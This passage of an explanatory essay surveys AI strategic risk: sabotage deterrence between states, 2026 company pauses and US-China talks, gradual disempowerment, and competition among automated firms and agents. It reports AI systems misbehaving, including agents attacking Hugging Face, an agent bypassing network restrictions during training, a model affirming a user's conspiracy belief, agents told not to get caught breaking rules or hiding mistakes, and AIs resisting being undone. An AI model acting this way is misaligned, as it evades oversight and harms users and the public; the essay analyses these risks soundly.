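If *k* is zero, the starter has nothing to lose by trying. If sabotage succeeds half the time, the threat of it deters the starter only when *k* is above 1/4. For the threat to work, the starter must stand to lose something beyond the project itself, whether through wasted investment or the risk of a wider war.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat is useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. Defending a project against sabotage takes money and staff that would otherwise go to research. If governments reserve their worst threats for fully automated research, a rival also has a reason to choose a safer method. This argument is more modest than claiming that the threat would prevent superintelligence, and it is easier to defend.

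### Can a government see what its rival is doing?

Sabotage works as a deterrent only if governments can tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can in his AI Frontiers commentary, *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Satellites and spies can follow chips and data centres, but progress may come from algorithms. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost much less to develop than comparable US systems. Research also takes place at a dozen or more US companies, some with several sites, and a breakthrough might be complete before anyone outside noticed.

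Overestimating or underestimating a rival's AI progress could be disastrous. In one of Arnold's examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips and mistakes this for a sign of a breakthrough, when China is only preparing a national cloud service. In another, American spies miss a powerful new model design and China gets superintelligence first. Because missing a real threat looks like the worse error, a nervous government would tend to act on weak evidence. Its rival would know this and might therefore attack first.

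When a threat is rare, most alarms can be false even if the spies are good. Suppose a rival has a 2% chance of starting a fully automated project in a given year. Spies would notice such a project 90% of the time, but would also raise an alarm in 5% of the years without one. About 73% of their alarms would then be false.

Even with access to Anthropic's internal data and employees, METR could estimate only roughly how much the company's progress had sped up. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgment with much less information.

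A related dispute concerns red lines, the actions that would trigger an attack. RAND's critics see no obvious threshold. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree, arguing that a huge fleet of AI systems building the next generation without people would clearly justify disruption. They add that a threat can deter without an exact trigger. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested how destructive it would have to be.

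The line Hendrycks and Khoja propose, between AI doing most of the research and AI doing all of it, is clear as a definition but hard to apply, because companies hand research over gradually and no single day will mark the change. The comparison with cyberattacks is also imperfect, since everyone can see a power cut but not everyone can see that a laboratory has been automated. Hendrycks and Khoja expect continual talks between governments to make the line clearer over time, which assumes that rivals will keep talking as tension rises.

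### Does the threat make war more likely?

Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* restates a reply he wrote with two RAND colleagues. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI sites in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons, so the threat of such an attack isn't credible. A country might also finish its superintelligence before being attacked and use it to prevent the attack. Because nobody would know when the critical moment had arrived, each side would watch the other with near paranoia, in what they called a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

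Hendrycks and Khoja reply that critics are blaming their proposal for dangers that come from the race itself, since governments will fear one another's AI projects with or without a written doctrine. Russia, which has a weak AI industry, might even prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. They think agreed escalation steps, inspections and regular communication would make the race less dangerous than leaving each government to improvise.

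They are right that the incentive exists without the doctrine, and Chan and colleagues also warn that rivals might strike before an opponent's lead became decisive. But a doctrine can add to the danger, because military staffs would draw up plans for attacks and officials would come under pressure to carry them out once a rival crossed a declared line. The argument that governments will do this anyway is also a prediction, and Mazarr says neither country seems to think in these terms so far. According to most reports he has seen, Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual and care as much about using AI widely as about having the best model.

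The two sides disagree most sharply about whether governments should protect their AI projects from attack. Mazarr wants them to disperse and defend their AI infrastructure, promise not to strike first, and prepare society for AI-related emergencies. He argues that the Cold War did not become open war because neither side could disarm the other, whereas MAIM depends on AI projects staying easy to disable. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes resilience instead of an all-out race. Hendrycks and Khoja fear that heavy protection would look like a bid for dominance.

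Each position has a weakness. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if AI projects became very resistant to hacking and other sabotage, a government that still wanted to stop one could do so only with missiles. Mazarr's plan avoids such strikes only if no government becomes desperate enough to launch them. He expects superintelligence to arrive in many small, uneven steps, so that nobody faces sudden defeat. If AI research accelerated tenfold within a year or two, those steps might come too close together to rule out sudden defeat.

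### Who slowed down in 2026?

AI companies slowed some of their work several times in 2026, mostly on their own and for short periods. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had stopped outside cyber tests and paused riskier training environments for several weeks.

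In September an OpenAI agent got around network restrictions during training and contacted an outside chatbot. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026), the company then said it would pause all other training, testing and use with tools for its most capable models. It later shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

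These decisions look like the case in Conitzer's game where *r* is above 1 and damages add up. Each company judged that an activity was bad for itself and stopped without waiting for a competitor to do the same. A model that attacks outsiders brings legal and commercial trouble to its maker, so being cautious was in each company's own interest. The decisions are weaker evidence of what a company would do if it had to give up self-improvement for years.

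Anthropic had already made its longer-term restraint depend on its rivals. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that in February the company dropped a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its rivals. The reasoning is that one company's restraint does little good when another is already taking the risk.

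Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a way out of the race in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026): outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for others. Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, and Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety concerns.

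Altman's promise to match Anthropic fits a Stag Hunt, where restraint is the best choice as long as others join in. But he promised to match its use of evaluators, who can show how fast a company is moving without necessarily slowing it down. Zuckerberg's answer makes sense if *r* is small, or if each company bears enough of the damage to be careful anyway. Slowing down together is harder when one large company thinks it is playing a different game. A White House accord that six technology companies signed on 29 September doesn't settle the matter either. It is voluntary and covers internal controls and outside auditors.

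METR's November assessment found that Anthropic's progress had sped up. On 22 November, Wang, who co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*, wrote that AI researchers would have to leave the "default path" for people to stay in control. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Yassamin Ansari, a member of Congress, shared his essay and called for an urgent pause in advanced AI development.

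### What did Washington and Beijing agree?

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to a new dialogue on AI risk, but they have not announced any limit on self-improvement. The White House said the dialogue was due to meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The "super intelligence" in that title is the Trump administration's name for AI in general. China called the dialogue an "important pathway" (The Express Tribune, 2026, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*). The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said it would aim to prevent misunderstandings, share good ways to test advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents (Mint, *Trump's Treasury Secretary*).

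President Trump and President Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI, and not to let AI launch major military operations on its own. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the Chinese news agency Xinhua, which said that Xi had urged the two countries to keep AI under human control. But VOA notes that neither government included the agreement in a written statement, and Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) reports that neither has explained how it will work.

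The agreement could still make war less likely. If people have to approve an attack, they have a chance to notice a false alarm, and an incident channel would let one government ask another about suspicious activity before acting on it. Both countries benefit from these safeguards, but each may be tempted to cheat. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's military wants to use AI to decide faster than its opponents. If faster decisions win battles, keeping people involved is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and a spoken promise will not be enough to keep either country from cheating.

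None of this restrains the race to build better AI. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in other countries. Bessent told CNBC that the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. Trump said he and Xi wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but he also told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins", according to Frudd (2026) in *Bessent*. Leaders who believe this will see coming second as a severe loss, so both countries will keep racing even when they would prefer not to.

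### What would an agreement have to check?

A pact to hold back from full self-improvement would need a way to detect cheating. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest tracking where chips are and using AI to help inspect data centres, and they argue that governments would accept such measures only under the threat of sabotage. Amodei's evaluators could do a similar job between companies. In both cases an inspector must find out what the chips are doing, because the same data centre can serve customers one day and run automated research the next. Counting chips would not reveal an intelligence explosion that came from better software alone.

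Inspections can work without catching every cheater. In the Stag Hunt with *r* at 1.5, a country does better to wait if its rival has less than a one-third chance of going ahead. If the rival would cheat 60% of the time and inspectors catch and stop 60% of attempts, the chance of a successful attempt falls to 24%, which is below one-third. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, the same inspections would also have to carry a penalty large enough to make cheating not worth the risk.

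Inspectors also have to visit often enough to catch an attempt while it can still be stopped. Visits every three months might be enough at today's pace. If AI research sped up tenfold, a country that began cheating just after one visit could make 30 months' worth of progress at today's pace before the next.

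## Could people lose influence gradually while every system does as it is told?

Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that people could also lose influence, perhaps permanently, without a war, a coup or an AI that disobeys anyone. They describe how companies, governments and individuals might each hand work to AI because it does the work better, until the institutions people depend on no longer need human involvement.

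### Why institutions serve people

Institutions serve people partly because of laws and elections, and partly because they need people. A company needs workers and customers. A government needs taxes, public consent, and the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who can stop a coup by refusing to take part. Newspapers and political movements need attention. People can withhold all of these, so whoever runs an institution has a reason to keep people fairly content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that economies, states and cultures have stayed in line with human interests only because none of them could thrive without human participation.

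AI could remove institutions' need for people. If it does a job better or more cheaply, an employer who keeps people in the job will lose business to one who doesn't. An army that waits for human officers may lose to one that doesn't. This can happen without anyone wanting to push people out, because managers who resist the change are replaced by those who accept it. Some AI researchers expect this in their own field. One professor told Field and colleagues that once AI could carry out whole research cycles, "the human will become the bottleneck" and companies would try to remove people "by all means".

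Institutions that no longer need people can then drift away from what people want. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026), a critique of the argument, summarises how Kulveit and colleagues expect this to happen. People lose their jobs and their part in economic decisions. In culture, AI produces a growing share of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit their weaknesses. The state becomes an effective bureaucracy run by AI, with no working way for citizens to take part.

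Each of these changes makes the others harder to reverse. Suppose voters want a law that reserves some jobs for people. Companies that profit from AI will lobby against it, and a government that gets most of its revenue from those companies has a reason to listen. Voters may also form their opinion of the law from AI-generated articles and conversations with AI. People can normally use the state to correct the economy, or public opinion to correct the state, but here the same pressure affects all three.

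People could lose influence gradually without any AI pursuing a wrong goal. A bank's system can judge loans accurately, a ministry's can find tax fraud and a studio's can write films that audiences enjoy. Testing these systems for dangerous abilities would reveal nothing wrong. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) lists gradual loss of control separately from the sudden kind, and notes that AI companies' capability tests typically concentrate on sudden loss of control, cyberattacks and weapons of mass destruction.

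### A state that stops living on wages

A hypothetical country shows how a state's incentives could change. Its people earn $600 billion a year in wages. Its owners of land, offices and machines earn another $400 billion, but only while people are at work. The government taxes all income at 30%. AI then adds income that needs almost no workers.

| | Before AI | Partly automated | Almost fully automated |
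|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 600 | 300 |
| Owners' income that depends on workers | 400 | 400 | 0 |
| Owners' income from AI that runs without workers | 0 | 1,000 | 5,700 |
| Government revenue | 300 | 600 | 1,800 |
| Share of revenue from wages | 60% | 30% | 5% |
| Share of yearly revenue lost if everyone strikes for a month | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.4% |

Few voters would object to the middle column, because wages haven't fallen and the government has twice as much to spend. But a general strike now costs the government half the share of its revenue that it did before, and by the last column a strike would hardly reduce revenue at all.

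The government also has less reason to invest in people. Suppose before AI, spending 10 on schools raises wages enough to bring in 15 in extra tax. Even a selfish ruler would build the schools. If AI later does most of the jobs those pupils would have taken, the same spending might bring in only 3, and the ruler would do better to build power stations for data centres.

In the last column, the government could replace all the lost wages and still have five times its original revenue. But it no longer needs the workers, so whether it replaces their wages depends on elections, courts or goodwill.

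Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine argue in *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), a series of essays, that such incentives already exist in states that live on oil or minerals. Economists call these rentier states because they earn rents from a resource instead of taxing a productive population. They often do worse than countries with more varied economies at raising ordinary people's living standards. The richest countries tend to have well-educated citizens with a lot of freedom, who have bargaining power because their leaders need them for the economy and the army. Similarly, companies that need skilled staff have to pay them well. Drago and Laine expect AI to put powerful people everywhere in the position of a rentier state's rulers.

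*By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI*, an earlier essay that became part of the series, uses "capital" to mean factories and data centres as well as money. Its main concern is that society will have less reason to care about people in general and that those who already hold power will become harder to challenge, not that some people will be richer than others.

The comparison with oil states supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that the outcome is inevitable. Norway has a lot of oil and is still a prosperous democracy. In a discussion of *The Intelligence Curse* on LessWrong, one reader objected to contrasting Norway with the Congo, because the two countries differ in too many ways for the contrast to prove that good institutions made the difference. That criticism is fair, and it applies to the evidence for the curse as well as the evidence for a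 remedy. The comparison with oil states may also understate the danger, because even an oil state needs people to staff its army, police and ministries, and AI could eventually do that work too.

### Obeying the measurement

Drago and Laine argue that under the intelligence curse, a few people may keep their power because they own or govern the AI, even if they never planned to seize it. Kulveit and colleagues argue more broadly in *Gradual Disempowerment* that owners and rulers can lose control too, because anyone who insists on making the decisions personally will fall behind a competitor who lets AI make them.

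Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) describes two ways AI could go badly, the first of which is slow. Trial and error works well for goals that can be measured quickly. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. It is harder to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice this way, because no quick measurement shows whether the help succeeded. AI makes trial and error far more powerful, so it widens the gap between how well people can pursue these two kinds of goal.

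Christiano expects people to use measurable substitutes for what they care about, and expects the two to diverge eventually. A police force that aims to reduce complaints may first do so by preventing crime, and later by hiding its failures and discouraging people from complaining. Investors may own shares in very profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, while advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. For a while people notice such problems and choose better measurements. As society becomes more complex, they need AI to help notice and correct the problems, and that AI also works towards something measurable.

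People would be getting richer during much of this, and informed observers could honestly disagree about whether anything was wrong. Some countries might slow down, but they would fall behind economically and militarily. Christiano thinks there may never be a moment when everyone agrees that things have gone badly wrong.

This scenario resembles the paperclip case because each system does what it is told, but its instructions differ from what people want. Goals are misspecified across thousands of systems instead of in one. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on such misspecification. In their account, workers would lose their bargaining power even if an AI understood their employer's wishes perfectly.

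### Drift or collapse?

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes decisive from accumulative risks by how the catastrophe arrives. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that kills everyone or permanently ruins humanity's prospects. An accumulative risk builds up through smaller disruptions, which weaken society until a further shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually minor emissions add up to a large total.

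Her illustration is set in 2040. AI-generated falsehoods have made public debate nearly impossible, criminals break into household devices, and small laboratories use AI to develop pathogens. Governments watch almost everyone. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few of the promised new jobs have appeared. Any one of these problems might be manageable, but together they leave society fragile because each makes the others harder to handle. For example, a government that faces resistance to its surveillance may respond with more surveillance, which provokes more resistance.

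In Kasirzadeh's scenario, harms build up gradually but end in a breakdown that everybody would notice, whereas the world of *Gradual Disempowerment* could stay orderly and productive while people mattered less and less. Several of her disruptions also involve criminals or faulty systems, so her account doesn't depend on AI doing as it is told. Her main contribution is to question why researchers have often treated present harms, such as surveillance and misinformation, as a separate subject from human extinction. If harms accumulate as she describes, work on present harms is also work on preventing extinction. That conclusion depends on how strongly the harms reinforce one another, and she illustrates such links but doesn't measure them.

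### What does faster progress change?

Rapid self-improvement could shorten gradual disempowerment from generations to years. Suppose that at today's pace AI would take 60 years to replace most human work. A country that votes every four years would hold 15 elections in that time, each a chance to change course. If AI replaced that work ten times as fast, the country would hold only one or two. Past corrections have been slow. Britain extended the vote to most working people in stages between 1832 and 1918, while industry was transforming their lives.

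But faster research doesn't speed up everything equally. If 20 of the 60 years are spent waiting for better AI and 40 are spent waiting for organisations to adopt it, making research ten times faster shortens the total only to 42 years. Slow adoption is a better protection here than against weapons, because people lose their bargaining power only when AI does a large share of the work. It would protect them less if more capable AI were also easier to adopt. A system that can do a whole job by email requires less reorganisation than one that can do only parts of it, and new companies can start without the staff that older ones employ.

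The process may also become impossible to reverse well before it is complete. On AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI risk, Christiano imagined people delegating work to 100 billion AI "employees". Almost everyone doing anything in the world would then be an AI that did not want the change undone, and together these AIs would be far more powerful than people and could prevent anyone from undoing it. This goes further than the argument about bargaining power, since it assumes that the systems would resist. Even if they did not, a country that had closed its training colleges and lost its experienced staff could not quickly return the work to people.

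If self-improvement is extremely fast, people may have little time to lose influence gradually. In the comments on *What failure looks like*, Christiano says he expects potentially catastrophic AI to arrive only shortly before progress becomes explosive, so the slow phase could look brief from outside. He writes that if people had AI advanced enough to enclose the sun in solar collectors by 2050, it isn't clear that anyone would care what happened in 2048 and 2049. He describes the slow phase at length because he thinks it contains the last chances to prevent the disaster. In the post, he also says that with fast enough progress, the same problems could develop inside one AI laboratory rather than across society.

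The LessWrong reader who disputed the Norway comparison also objected that the scenario in *The Intelligence Curse*, mass unemployment under a stable group of AI owners, seems to assume that progress stops when AI can do every job but isn't yet dangerous in other ways. This is a good reason to doubt that such a society would last long. But losing bargaining power would still be harmful, because people without it would be in a poor position to deal with whatever came next. The gradual route is most distinct from the others when AI improves too fast for politics to adjust but not so fast that a sudden disaster comes first.

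### Are people already handing over influence?

Early signs could appear in employment figures, especially for young workers, because employers can stop hiring beginners without dismissing anyone. A fall in young workers' employment in jobs that AI can do would fit the argument, but remote work could also explain it. Many of the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming, are also easy to do from home, and employers may avoid hiring beginners they would have to train remotely. To separate the two causes, researchers would need to compare jobs that suit remote work equally well but differ in how much of the work AI can do. Even a clear effect of AI on hiring would support only the first step of the argument, because young programmers can lose work without workers in general losing their influence over companies or governments.

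Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence about judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, they analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Anthropic's Claude models from one week of December 2025. They looked for three kinds of conversation: those that could distort a person's beliefs, those in which a person left moral judgements to the AI, and those in which a person left personal decisions or actions to it.

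Over 50 to 100 exchanges, some users asked the AI for the exact wording of their romantic messages and when to send them, and they appeared to send the text with little or no change. Others called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. In the most serious cases of distorted belief, the AI repeatedly affirmed a user's belief that they were the victim of an elaborate conspiracy.

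Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a serious risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such cases daily. The researchers found signs that people had acted against their own values, such as later regret over a message, in 0.018% of conversations. This is probably an underestimate, because people who regret following the AI's advice may never return to say so.

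The risk was concentrated in personal matters. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle showed at least a moderate risk of one of the three problems, compared with less than 1% of those about software development. People can therefore use AI heavily at work without handing over judgements about their own lives.

Among conversations on which users chose to give feedback, moderate and severe cases became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers can't say whether AI, its users or the kind of person who gives feedback had changed. Users also gave these cases a thumbs-up more often than average, so developers who train AI on such ratings may reward it for encouraging people to defer to it.

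The study has important limits. Claude models did the sorting and rating. Their ratings fell within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but the scale had only four levels, so a "moderate" rating counted as close even when the person had chosen "mild". The researchers also looked at single conversations and could not see the rest of people's lives. Two of the four authors were at Anthropic, and the other two had helped write *Gradual Disempowerment*.

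Sharma and colleagues separate what they measured from the larger argument. Someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars because they have GPS has lost a skill but isn't necessarily disempowered, and deferring to a good doctor can be sensible. The researchers suggest a possible link between their measurements and that argument through teams of people and AI, which may outcompete people working alone before AI works independently. If the people in those teams stop checking whether the work reflects their values, the results could drift from those values even though a person's name is on them.

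One of the study's examples shows how this could affect politics. A person who wants to protect a forest is short of time and asks an AI to write a public comment on a plan to clear it. If the comment doesn't express the person's real view, the official who reads it is misinformed about what the person thinks, even though the person has taken part in the decision. Thousands of such comments could make a consultation a poor guide to public opinion. The study doesn't show that this is happening, but governments could check by asking people whether they agree with the comments sent in their names.

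### Would helpful AI warn people?

One objection is that AI systems that really do what people want should warn their users about disempowerment and help them prevent it. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, made a version of this objection in the comments on Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like*. He thinks the in-between world that Christiano describes is unstable. People with fairly trustworthy AI would immediately use it to build more trustworthy AI and undo most of the harm, such as manipulation by websites designed to get clicks. If people had already lost the power to undo it, they would soon lose nearly all control.

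Earlier in the same discussion, Christiano described how people might solve enough of the problem to prevent obvious failures, such as AI that kills people or tampers with cameras, without solving the rest. Everything people could observe would still look fine, and the facts that showed what was wrong would be too complicated for them to understand. His median expectation was that people would avoid catastrophe, and he didn't present this scenario as the most likely future.

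This is a plausible reason why AI that aims at measurements might give no warning. It is less convincing for the AI in *Gradual Disempowerment*, which might understand the danger and explain it clearly. But a warning doesn't change anyone's incentives. A factory owner whose AI explains that automation will weaken workers everywhere still loses business by being the only one to refuse to automate. Good advice could, however, help owners, workers and governments find an agreement that they all prefer and check that the others are keeping it. Helpful AI is therefore a reason for hope if many people have it and can act together on its advice.

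### Don't owners and voters stay in charge?

In the example of the changing state, every factory still has a human owner and every adult can still vote. Voters could demand a share of the 5,700 that AI earns, and shareholders could replace a board that ignored them. This power is the most important difference between a democracy and a kingdom funded by oil, and the argument in *The Intelligence Curse* depends on it mattering less over time.

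Kulveit and colleagues argue that legal rights also depend on people who will uphold them. Once AI does the work of officials and soldiers, people may keep the right to vote but lose the means of defending it. Owners face a different problem. Christiano's investors, for example, have the final say over their companies but rely on AI for everything they know about them.

These answers show that people could keep legal control but lose real influence, not that they must. A vote doesn't lose its force as soon as wages fall below 5% of revenue. While governments still need them, voters could spread ownership of AI widely or require that people hold certain posts in courts and the police. Such measures would make a country less efficient, and it may worry about less careful rivals, but with six times its original revenue it can afford some inefficiency.

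### Why would this time be different?

Earlier automation did not disempower people. As machines took over most farm work and much factory work, ordinary people in many countries became richer and gained the vote.

Kulveit and colleagues' argument gives a reason why that record may not be a guide. Earlier machines replaced particular kinds of work and needed people for the rest, including designing, repairing and managing the machines. Workers who left farms could do other work that employers needed. The argument concerns AI that is better than human experts in many connected fields at once, and such AI could also take the new jobs. The record is therefore good evidence against alarm about AI that does some tasks, but much weaker evidence about AI that does nearly all of them, a case nobody has observed.

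History also suggests that people resist. Jedlička objects that Kulveit and colleagues, like Kasirzadeh, describe a society that slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. In their accounts, feedback between parts of society only makes matters worse, whereas real societies also produce protests, new laws and changes of mind. He cites the historian Alex Roland, who wrote that technology creates options but people decide whether to take them.

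The criticism is partly unfair, because *Gradual Disempowerment* does consider whether people would notice and coordinate. It argues that they might not, since the same pressures weaken every institution they could use. But Jedlička is right that this leaves out how people behave when they expect a change. A bank can fail because its customers believe it will and withdraw their money. Similarly, workers who believe that AI will soon replace them may strike, vote for a ban or turn on AI companies long before it does. He calls such a break a "social singularity", and he thinks the most serious disruptions may come from these reactions as well as from the technology.

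Conflict of this kind could be dangerous, and people might not win. But its timing would help them, because people have the most leverage while employers and governments still need them. In the worked example, a month-long general strike costs the government a twelfth of its yearly revenue before automation begins. By the time wages have halved, the same strike costs it less than half a percent.

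## Could competition and industrial growth do the damage with nobody steering?

Competing firms and countries could ruin the conditions people live in even if nobody wanted to. Firms that no longer needed people as workers or customers would have little reason to leave them farmland, water or a tolerable climate. The claim that people would fail to stop this is weaker than the physical part of the argument, which is fairly strong. A fully automated economy could probably double in size every year or two, and about six doublings of today's energy use would noticeably heat the planet.

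### Processes that don't depend on who takes part

Critch (2021), in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, describes processes that tend to reach the same result regardless of which people, firms or machines carry out the steps. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person gets distracted, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. The group still arrives even if different people lead at different times. He calls such a process robust because it recovers from interruptions, and agent-agnostic because people can swap roles without changing the outcome.

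Thomas Krendl Gilbert, who advised Critch on the idea, says that a market's structure can explain an outcome better than any one firm's behaviour. That structure includes monopolies, unions and how easily companies can capture their regulators.

### The production web

Critch's main example is a fictional story about a "production web" of automated companies, which he retold with Stuart Russell two years later (Critch and Russell, 2023, in *TASRA*). It runs roughly as follows.

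1. Competing software companies sell AI assistants that help managers make decisions. Managers find that the assistants can do almost their whole job.
2. Automated companies negotiate faster and produce more cheaply. Companies that insist on keeping people in charge lose business, and most either automate or close.
3. Automated companies prefer to trade with one another because human partners are slow. Firms in materials, construction, utilities and freight join with robotic manufacturers, and together they can make everything they need.
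4. Goods become cheap and most people live better, many of them on generous severance pay. Regulators can't follow the transactions, and company boards can't tell whether the firms are serving people or merely appeasing them.
5. The firms no longer need people, but people now depend on the firms. Production uses up farmland, drinking water and even oxygen, and the firms' facilities are too well protected and too necessary to shut down.

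In the best ending, people shut the firms down and then endure decades of economic disruption and perhaps famine. Critch and Russell compare people's dependence on the firms to that of ants that feed on acacia trees. The ants eventually lose the ability to digest anything else and end up protecting the trees.

The first four steps resemble the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe, which people might survive for a long time. The fifth adds a physical danger because it could leave them without food and water.

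### Why doesn't replacing one firm stop it?

If a government forces one company to put people back in charge, or gives the company's AI a strong concern for human welfare, the company may become slower. Its customers would then move to faster competitors, and the web of companies would continue without it. Critch describes competition as a control loop, a feedback process that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat corrects the temperature.

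He supports this point with variations on the story that all end the same way. In one version, AI replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the web instead of losing its business to digital currencies, and governments demand detailed reports. Some countries then loosen their rules to attract automated firms, and stricter countries either do the same or lose economic importance.

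Critch still treats the goals of individual systems as important. He recommends both giving AI systems strong preferences against pushing people aside and reducing the pressure to compete. Changing a whole group's plan can be easier than holding back one member, just as it may be easier to persuade everyone to skip the restaurant than one person to go home alone.

The story isn't a pure case of harm without wrong goals, because the companies' AI learned its aims by imitating business leaders and nobody can read those aims directly. One reviewer of Critch's post on LessWrong praised it but thought that most of the danger comes from agents and that the story draws attention to the wrong problems. Still, the companies in the story don't need a shared plan to cause the harm.

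### Who would be responsible?

Critch and Russell classify large-scale harms from AI by who is accountable for them. They use a decision tree, so every case falls into a category.

| Type of harm | Who creates the AI, and what they expect |
|---|---|
| Diffusion of responsibility | Many creators, none of whom is mainly accountable |
| Bigger than expected | One group, which expects no major effect on society |
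| Worse than expected | One group, which expects a large effect but no serious harm |
| Wilful indifference | One group, which foresees harm as a side effect and goes ahead |
| Criminal weaponisation | A group outside government that intends harm |
| State weaponisation | A government that intends harm |

The paperclip case belongs under "worse than expected", while the production web belongs under "diffusion of responsibility". Critch and Russell's real example of diffused responsibility is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading programs from many companies interacted and wiped more than $1 trillion off the US stock market within minutes. People were able to reverse the damage afterwards. The crash shows that automated systems can together cause harm that no owner intended, but not that such harm would last.

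### Does natural selection apply to AI?

In the production web, competition selects companies. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will also select AI systems, and that the winners will tend to be selfish, meaning that they spread at people's expense, whether or not they have selfish feelings. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) gives the example of AI that helps people build more intelligent successors which happen to be harder to understand. This reduces human control even if the AI didn't intend it to.

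The argument relies on the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection. Individuals must differ, they must pass on their characteristics, and some variants must spread faster than others. These conditions don't require genes. Companies give their AI agents different instructions and tools, copy the designs that work, and drop the ones that don't.

In Hendrycks's example of the danger, one company tells its agent never to break the law, and another tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent has more options and will sometimes earn more, so other companies may give their agents the same instruction.

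A small advantage can be enough. Suppose 1% of the agents in use will break rules when detection is unlikely, and companies copy these agents 10% more often than the rest each time they replace their systems. After *n* rounds, the ratio of rule-breakers to others is

(1/99) × 1.1ⁿ

Rule-breakers make up half of all agents after about 48 rounds. But if inspectors remove a tenth of the rule-breakers each round, the multiplier falls from 1.1 to 0.99 and the rule-breakers' share slowly shrinks. Selection favours whatever behaviour the market and the law reward, so it doesn't always favour selfish AI.

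One objection is that developers choose what to copy, which makes the process more like breeding than natural selection, and breeding turned wolves into dogs that are mostly safe around children. Hendrycks replies that developers have less choice than breeders do, because a company that puts safety first may lose customers to one that doesn't. Even if some developers build altruistic AI, he expects less altruistic AI to outcompete it.

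Competition favors unsafe agents only where safety makes a product less attractive. Companies don't want agents that deceive them, lose their money or expose them to lawsuits, so competition should remove many of the worst traits. Competition protects outsiders much less, because an agent that quietly pollutes a river may suit its owner. An agent that hides its mistakes may also look better to its owner than one that reports them.

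Hendrycks also imagines AIs evolving through millions or billions of generations in a human lifetime. That pace could apply to instructions and small programs, which software can change in seconds. It doesn't fit today's leading models, which take months to train and come from a handful of companies. With so few models, there is less variation for competition to select from, though a bad trait in one of them would reach a large share of users at once.

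### A rich economy with nobody to enjoy it

If competition keeps removing whatever doesn't add to output, it could eventually remove everything that makes output worth having. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined a society full of economic and technological marvels with no conscious beings left to benefit, which he compared to a Disneyland with no children. Critch cites a similar idea, the blogger Scott Alexander's "ascended economy", in which a network of companies runs without people and gradually comes to disregard their values.

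In Bostrom's scenario, unlike in the paperclip case, the economy might make a huge variety of sophisticated things, and nobody need have chosen a foolish goal. The loss comes from competition between minds, because if enjoying music or friendship uses time and energy without raising output, systems that lack such experiences have an advantage. This assumes that efficient AI systems would not be conscious. If they were, someone might still benefit, though perhaps not people.

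### How fast could robots build robots?

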